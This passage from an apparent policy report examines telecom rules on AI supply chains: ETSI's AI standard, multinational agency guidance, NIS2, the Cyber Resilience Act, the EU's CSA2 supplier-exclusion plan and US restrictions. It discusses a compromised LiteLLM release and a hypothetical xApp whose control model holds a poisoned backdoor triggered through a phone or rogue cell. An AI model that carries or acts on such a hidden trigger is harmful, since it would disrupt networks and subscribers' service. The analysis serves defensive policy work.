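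Real values for *c* and *d* in telecom are hard to find. GSMA says SBOM practice is "still evolving" and mentions incompatible formats, false positives and difficulty working at scale. In early 2025, the O-RAN Alliance polled its operator members on their priorities. The six security priorities it reported include encryption, certificates and product certification, but not inventories or AI models. The poll came before the attacks of 2026, and operators might answer differently now.

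The GSMA advises operators to require vendors to pass security obligations on to their own suppliers. An operator could use the same clauses to make vendors list the training tools, datasets and hashes that the minimum SBOM leaves out. To check how complete the vendors' inventories are, it could scan its containers, pick 50 installed packages at random and count how many the inventories include. It could also name a package without warning and time how long staff take to list every xApp and vendor that uses it.

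## Rules for suppliers in telecom and other sectors

An operator can require security checks in its contracts, but a small operator may lack the bargaining power to make a large vendor accept them. Governments and standards bodies can set the same terms for every buyer. Their rules include checking rules, which require companies to examine or document a component, and exclusion rules, which ban a supplier regardless of what an examination finds, usually because lawmakers distrust the government the supplier answers to.

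### ETSI's standard for AI systems

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) is a European Standard for AI in any industry, separate from the O-RAN rules that ETSI also publishes. Its 13 principles run from design to disposal, and it assigns duties by role. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators deploy and maintain it, and data custodians control the data it uses. In the traffic-steering example, the xApp vendor is a developer and the mobile operator is a system operator. A mobile operator that retrains the LSTM on its own telemetry also takes on a developer's duties.

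Under ETSI's supply chain principle, developers and system operators must follow secure software supply chain processes. ETSI doesn't define these processes, so an operator that installed the newest version of every package each night could still claim to comply. A system operator that chooses a poorly documented or poorly secured model must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add controls to reduce it. ETSI gives the lack of another supplier as an example of a justification. An operator can therefore install an xApp whose vendor won't describe the training data if it meets these requirements.

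Developers and system operators must also re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use. This would expose a vendor's exaggerated accuracy claims, but probably not a backdoor.

The standard also requires anyone who uses an external component to assess its AI-specific risks, and it allows an AI system only the permissions it needs. Developers must publish hashes of the model components they release. If they train on public data, they must record where it came from, how they got it and how the model uses it, because people usually discover poisoned data after training, if at all. ETSI also recommends recording the date. A vendor with these records could check whether it had used a dataset later found to be poisoned. For private data, such as telemetry from another mobile operator, ETSI only recommends recording the source.

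Companies do not have to follow ETSI's AI cybersecurity standard, which ETSI claims is the first globally applicable European Standard on the subject, according to TelecomTV's *ETSI issues standard for AI model security*. ETSI gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards, but this deadline does not bind companies. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), lists no directive or regulation connected with the standard.

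Some standards have more legal weight because EU law presumes that a company following them complies with the part of the law they cover. The first such standard for the EU's AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). A telecom operator can still make the ETSI standard binding on a vendor by requiring it in the contract.

### The joint guidance on AI supply chains

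In March 2026, security agencies from at least eight countries published guidance on AI supply chain risks. News reports such as TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* credit it to the US National Security Agency (NSA). The summary of changes in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) describes it as an expanded version of an earlier publication, revised with the NSA and agencies from Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

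The agencies divide the AI supply chain into training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. NCSC-NZ's own page, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), combines infrastructure and hardware, so some accounts count five components instead of six. The agencies' list covers more than ETSI's standard, which has no provisions specific to chips or servers.

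Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance* summarises the measures that the guidance recommends. For data and models, organisations should use trusted sources, check integrity and keep a registry of verified models. For software, they should scan for malware, test, patch and keep a software bill of materials. They should also identify their suppliers' subcontractors and ask for AI bills of materials.

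Most of these measures have the same strengths and gaps as in the earlier cases. Malware scanners flagged the infected Lightning releases within minutes, but LiteLLM 1.107.0 would have passed an integrity check. The guidance creates no legal duties. According to TechInformed, the agencies intend buyers to use it when they question vendors and set requirements for them.

### Laws that require checks

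In the EU, the Network and Information Security Directive (NIS2) applies to organisations in critical sectors, including telecom operators. They must manage cybersecurity risks, including risks from suppliers, and report significant incidents to national authorities.

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers of hardware and software. According to WAM's *EU urges action to counter cyberattacks targeting refrigeration systems* (2026), since 11 September 2026 they have had to report severe incidents and actively exploited flaws, and from 11 December 2027 they must also design products securely, support them throughout their lives and deal with flaws without delay. An xApp vendor in December 2026 therefore has to report an attack on its product but has another year to meet the design requirements.

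Neither law treats a model as a special kind of component. The Cyber Resilience Act also largely exempts free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, including many of the packages an xApp depends on. However, from December 2027, a company that builds such a package into a product it sells will have to exercise due diligence on it.

The reporting rules may soon change. The member states agreed on a position on simplifying them in October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). A separate proposal would amend NIS2.

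In the United Kingdom, the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 makes operators responsible for the security of their networks, including risks from suppliers. The government first issued a code of practice in December 2022 to explain how larger operators can meet that duty. The code isn't strictly binding, but the regulator, Ofcom, can ask an operator that departs from it to explain why. These rules affect vendors mostly through their contracts with operators. Clifford Chance's *EU cyber reforms proposed including overhauled Cybersecurity Act* (2026) noted in February that Britain's proposed Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would regulate the most critical suppliers directly.

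### The EU's plan to exclude suppliers

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a replacement for the EU's Cybersecurity Act, known as CSA2. Part of it would remove "high-risk" suppliers from critical networks. As first drafted, the process for mobile networks would work as follows:

1. National authorities assess the risks to a supply chain, normally within six months.
2. The Commission decides whether to designate a country as a cybersecurity concern. It considers, for example, whether companies there must report software flaws to the state before anyone is known to have exploited them, and whether independent courts can correct abuses.
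3. The Commission looks for suppliers that are based in a designated country or under its control, gives them a chance to respond and publishes a list.
4. Mobile operators remove those suppliers' components from key parts of their networks within 36 months of the list's publication.

An operator that broke the ban could face a fine of up to 7% of its group's worldwide turnover, and regulators could withdraw its rights to use radio spectrum. A supplier could apply for an exemption by showing with clear evidence that its home state could not interfere. The Commission would have nine months to decide and could demand regular outside audits.

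Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to restrict high risk ICT suppliers* (2026) reports that, under the draft, a supplier can come under a country's control through ownership or by having executive management structures there.

At the start of December 2026, EU governments reportedly abandoned the second step. *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026) cites Politico's report that they feared economic retaliation from Beijing. Regulators would instead assess individual companies and keep the power to ban or remove their equipment. The Commission's draft already had an exceptional procedure for banning a single company that posed a significant risk to at least three member states. It isn't yet clear whether governments will expand that procedure or write a new one.

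CSA2 is not yet law, as its final text still has to go through the legislative procedure, according to the Russian report *Страны ЕС отказались от идеи объявлять целые государства киберугрозой* (2026). The 36-month deadline may also change, since governments want one that takes into account the level of risk, the state of the network and the alternatives, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*.

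For now, national governments decide whether to exclude suppliers. BISI's *EU's Evolving Governance of High-Risk Telecom Technology* reports that Sweden adopted binding measures that effectively exclude some suppliers from 5G, while France lets authorities refuse high-risk equipment in the core network or approve it only for a limited time. Many other member states have relied on non-binding guidance. Outside the EU, Britain ordered operators in 2022 to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

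### The American restrictions

Under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) keeps a Covered List of equipment and services that the government considers a national security risk. It includes telecom equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Carriers can't spend federal subsidies on listed products, and in late 2022 the FCC stopped approving new telecom equipment from these two companies for sale.

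Congress also set aside money to help smaller carriers replace equipment they already had. By contrast, the EU proposal could force companies to remove equipment they had acquired lawfully, according to Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026).

### Whether exclusion reaches AI

The list of key parts in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2026) covers the core network, the radio access network, and the systems that run and manage network functions as software. It doesn't mention AI software, models or accelerators. But the ban covers a listed supplier's components "in any form" within those parts, and authorities could ask what software an operator has installed. The ban would therefore probably apply to a listed company's xApp and to its accelerator in an AI-RAN server.

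Model weights are harder to classify. A European vendor might build a network agent on an open model from a Chinese company, such as Alibaba's Qwen. If the Chinese company were listed, the vendor's product might count as containing one of that company's components, depending on how the final law defines a component.

InfoCom's *Κλαδικοί φορείς ζητούν αξιολόγηση κινδύνου πριν από αποκλεισμούς προμηθευτών* (2026) reports on a joint letter from associations including Connect Europe and GSMA Europe, which represent telecom operators. The associations warn that excluding open models because of their country of origin could leave Europe dependent on a few proprietary models from outside the EU. They also expect limits on AI equipment to raise costs and slow the growth of data centres. Dropping country designation should ease the first concern, though a ban on one company could still cover its models.

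The American list can include software, since the FCC added the Russian company Kaspersky's security products in 2022. But the entries for Huawei and ZTE cover telecom and video surveillance equipment, which doesn't obviously include model weights.

### Can testing replace exclusion?

Supporters of exclusion argue that a state can compel a supplier to cooperate and that no test can prove a product is free of hidden functions. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity package* presents the framework as a response to "undue foreign interference" and critical dependencies. The claim about testing is sound. Tests of a sealed xApp can't cover every possible trigger, and a chip that matches its layout file can still contain a trojan that the designer put there. The supplier also sends updates for years, and an update can make a clean product malicious after it has passed every test.

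If companies must tell their government about a flaw before they have fixed it, the government's hackers can use the flaw against foreign networks in the meantime. The state may therefore not need the supplier to plant a backdoor, and testing the product for backdoors would not address this risk.

Critics can reply that the argument about testing applies to every supplier. Nobody can prove that European or American equipment is clean either, and the attackers behind the LiteLLM, Lightning and SolarWinds incidents all worked through suppliers that their victims had reason to trust. China applied the same reasoning to an American supplier when it questioned Nvidia about the H20 chip. The case for exclusion therefore depends on the claim that some suppliers are much more likely than others to be turned against their customers, which rests on intelligence and political judgement. CMS's *The CSA2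 digital sovereignty or protectionism* objects that the proposal gave too little weight to technical criteria.

Under its draft, the Commission could also require network segmentation, audited testing of hardware and software, or the disabling of remote access instead of imposing a ban. The industry associations want regulators to exclude a supplier only when such measures aren't enough. They would also limit restrictions based on a supplier's identity to components that the supplier can still access, update or influence after installation.

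That limit works better for a base station that receives updates from its maker than for an AI model. If an operator downloads a backdoored model and then cuts off all contact with its developer, the backdoor will still respond to a trigger that arrives through a phone or a rogue cell. Regulators would have to decide whether a planted trigger counts as influence after installation.

### Fewer suppliers

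Excluding suppliers also makes a network more dependent on those that remain. The Commission recognises the danger of relying on one supplier, and its draft would let it require operators to use several.

Suppose supplier *i* provides a share *sᵢ* of an operator's network and has a probability *pᵢ* of delivering a corrupted update in a given year. The expected share of the network affected each year is

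*E* = Σ *sᵢ* · *pᵢ*

If three suppliers have equal shares, two with a probability of 1% and one with 5%, *E* is about 2.3%. Excluding the riskiest supplier and dividing its share equally between the others lowers *E* to 1%, but one bad update can then reach half the network instead of a third. If all three suppliers had a probability of 1%, excluding one would leave *E* unchanged and still increase how much of the network one bad update could reach.

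The numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable values for *p*, but the example shows what the two sides disagree about. Excluding a supplier that is much riskier than the others can be worth the heavier reliance on those that remain. If it is only slightly riskier, the operator may be better off keeping all three and limiting what each can reach.

### The 30 to 40 billion euros

European operators object most strongly to the cost. TelecomTV's *What's up with… High-risk vendors, Telus, Telefónica* reports on a study by GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the operators' trade body, which estimates direct costs of €30 billion to €40 billion. This includes up to €22 billion for mobile networks, €5 billion for fixed networks and up to €12 billion for the transport links between sites. The study also predicts that mobile equipment costs would rise by 24%. Having fewer sellers is the more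 likely reason for the increase, though TelecomTV attributes it to greater competition.

Seven operators, including Deutsche Telekom, Orange, Telefónica and Vodafone, commissioned the study and supplied its data. They would pay these costs, so they have an interest in a high figure, though they also know best what equipment they own. The study was published before governments reportedly dropped country designation. The cost will now depend on which companies regulators name.

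The deadline matters a great deal. Suppose equipment lasts *T* years, the operator bought it at a steady rate, and each item stays in use until it wears out or the deadline arrives after *P* years. The share of the original purchase value that the operator loses is

*W* = ½ · (1 − *P*/*T*)²

If equipment lasts ten years, a three-year deadline for replacing it wastes about 25% of the purchase value, and a five-year deadline wastes 12.5%. The extra two years would halve this loss, though not the labour costs or any price rise, and would leave the distrusted equipment in place for longer.

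Governments have mixed motives too. The Next Web's *Germany and Spain push back on Brussels' plans to ban Huawei gear* (2026) reports that both countries want to keep these decisions at the national level, citing Chinese retaliation and the cost of building AI infrastructure. Agence Europe's *Mechanism for excluding high-risk suppliers from ICT supply chains remains controversial* reports that the supplier framework was the most disputed part of the proposal at a ministers' debate in June. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, made the opposite complaint in December, saying that refusing to name hostile states could reduce the EU's geopolitical influence.

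On cost, the Commission argues that voluntary measures have left many 5G sites with high-risk equipment, and that future 6G networks will build on those sites. Postponing replacement could therefore make it more expensive. This is plausible, but the draft's explanatory text gives no estimate of the cost of an attack to compare with the €30 billion to €40 billion.

### Medical devices and banks

Since 2023, manufacturers applying to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for clearance or approval to sell an internet-connected medical device have had to supply a software bill of materials covering its commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components. They must also submit a plan for dealing with flaws after the sale. The FDA can refuse an application that lacks these documents.

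Under the O-RAN rules, by contrast, an xApp vendor gives its inventory to the operator, and no public authority can delay the sale if the inventory is poor. An approval system might improve the inventories, but like the GSMA's NESAS scheme, it would have trouble with models that vendors retrain every month.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial companies to keep a register of their contracts with outside technology suppliers and make it available to supervisors. Supervisors can combine the registers to see how many banks depend on the same supplier, which no bank could work out alone. EU authorities also designate the most critical suppliers and oversee them directly.

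A register of contracts would miss the free version of LiteLLM, because its users have no contract with anyone. The most useful idea for such software is in CSA2, under which authorities could ask an operator for a machine-readable list of the components in its installed hardware and software, including transitive dependencies. The O-RAN minimum stops at the second level for open-source software, so an operator that collected only the minimum might be unable to provide this list. If governments keep the CSA2 power, it could do more against attacks like the one on LiteLLM than the exclusion list would.

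### Evidence that the duties work

None of the sources on these rules compares incidents before and after a duty took effect. The closest evidence is about company practices. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) summarises the 2026 assessment by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. On ENISA's index, member states score 89.91 out of 100 for the supply chain practices of organisations covered by NIS2. In a separate ENISA survey, however, 37% of organisations called supply chain risk management the hardest NIS2 requirement to implement.

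The survey's results were worse for companies that run IT systems for others. Of these, 45% took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, and 43% carried out no cybersecurity assessment in a year. A network operator that relies on such a company could run unpatched software even if its own procedures were excellent.

More than a third of organisations outside banking said they felt mostly unprepared. Banks apparently felt more prepared, which may be because they are supervised more tightly, but larger budgets and longer experience with regulators could equally explain it. Feeling prepared also doesn't necessarily mean having fewer incidents.

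ENISA rated the EU's threat level "substantial" for the two years to July 2026, the same as in its previous assessment. The rating provides little evidence of whether the rules work, because it measures the threat and not how well companies withstand it. Counts of reported incidents would also mislead, since a new duty to report raises them even if the number of attacks stays constant. A better study would compare companies covered by a law with similar companies that are not, using incidents that outsiders can observe, such as stolen credentials that turn up in criminal archives.

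### The rules and LiteLLM 1.107.0

The table shows the main duties for an operator or vendor in the EU, using the October LiteLLM release and an xApp with a backdoor in its model as examples.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | LiteLLM 1.107.0 | Backdoored xApp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI's AI standard | Voluntary | Operator: secure software processes and an inventory | Vendor: test and document the model. Operator: re-run evaluations and limit permissions |
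| Joint guidance | Advisory | Operator: scan, test and keep a software list | Operator: use trusted sources and a registry of verified models |
| NIS2 | In force | Operator: manage supplier risk and report a significant incident | The same |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties only | LiteLLM's company, if it counts as a manufacturer: report the incident | Vendor: report a severe incident or a flaw under active attack |
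| CSA2 exclusion | Proposal | Nobody, unless regulators list the company | Operator: remove the xApp if regulators list the vendor |

The attack came 40 days after the reporting duty in the Cyber Resilience Act began. The company behind LiteLLM sells an enterprise version, so it probably counts as a manufacturer if it sells in the EU, and would then have had to send a first warning within 24 hours. The malicious version was on PyPI for 104 minutes, so such a warning could have helped victims replace stolen keys but would probably not have prevented many installations.

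The decisive mistake was a leaked key that stayed valid from May to October. The key belonged to an experimental platform, which the future rules on secure product design might not cover, and NIS2 might not apply to a small software company. An operator's duties apply too late in the supply chain to correct that mistake. The operator could reduce the damage by waiting before installing new versions and by keeping its provider keys off build servers, but none of the rules in the table specifies either step.

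Exclusion would have made no difference. The attacker was an outsider who took over a supplier that no regulator had listed.

### The rules and a backdoored xApp

If the xApp's vendor is honest but has bought a poisoned control policy from someone else, ETSI's standard requires the vendor to assess that policy. The mobile operator must then assess the vendor, re-run evaluations and restrict the xApp's permissions. Both companies could do this properly and still miss the backdoor. If subscribers then lost service, NIS2 could require the operator to report a significant incident, but only if it recognised that the cause was an attack rather than an outdated model.

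A malicious vendor can also comply, because the duties to test and disclose depend on the vendor wanting to find problems. Against such a vendor, only the operator's limits on what the xApp may do offer much protection.

Lawmakers designed exclusion for this case. If regulators had listed the vendor, the operator would have to remove the xApp even if nobody had found the trigger. But regulators have to list the right company. Under the Commission's draft, operators do not have to investigate who controls their suppliers and may rely on what the authorities tell them. An attacker that set up a small software company inside the EU would stay off the list until an authority found out who was behind it.
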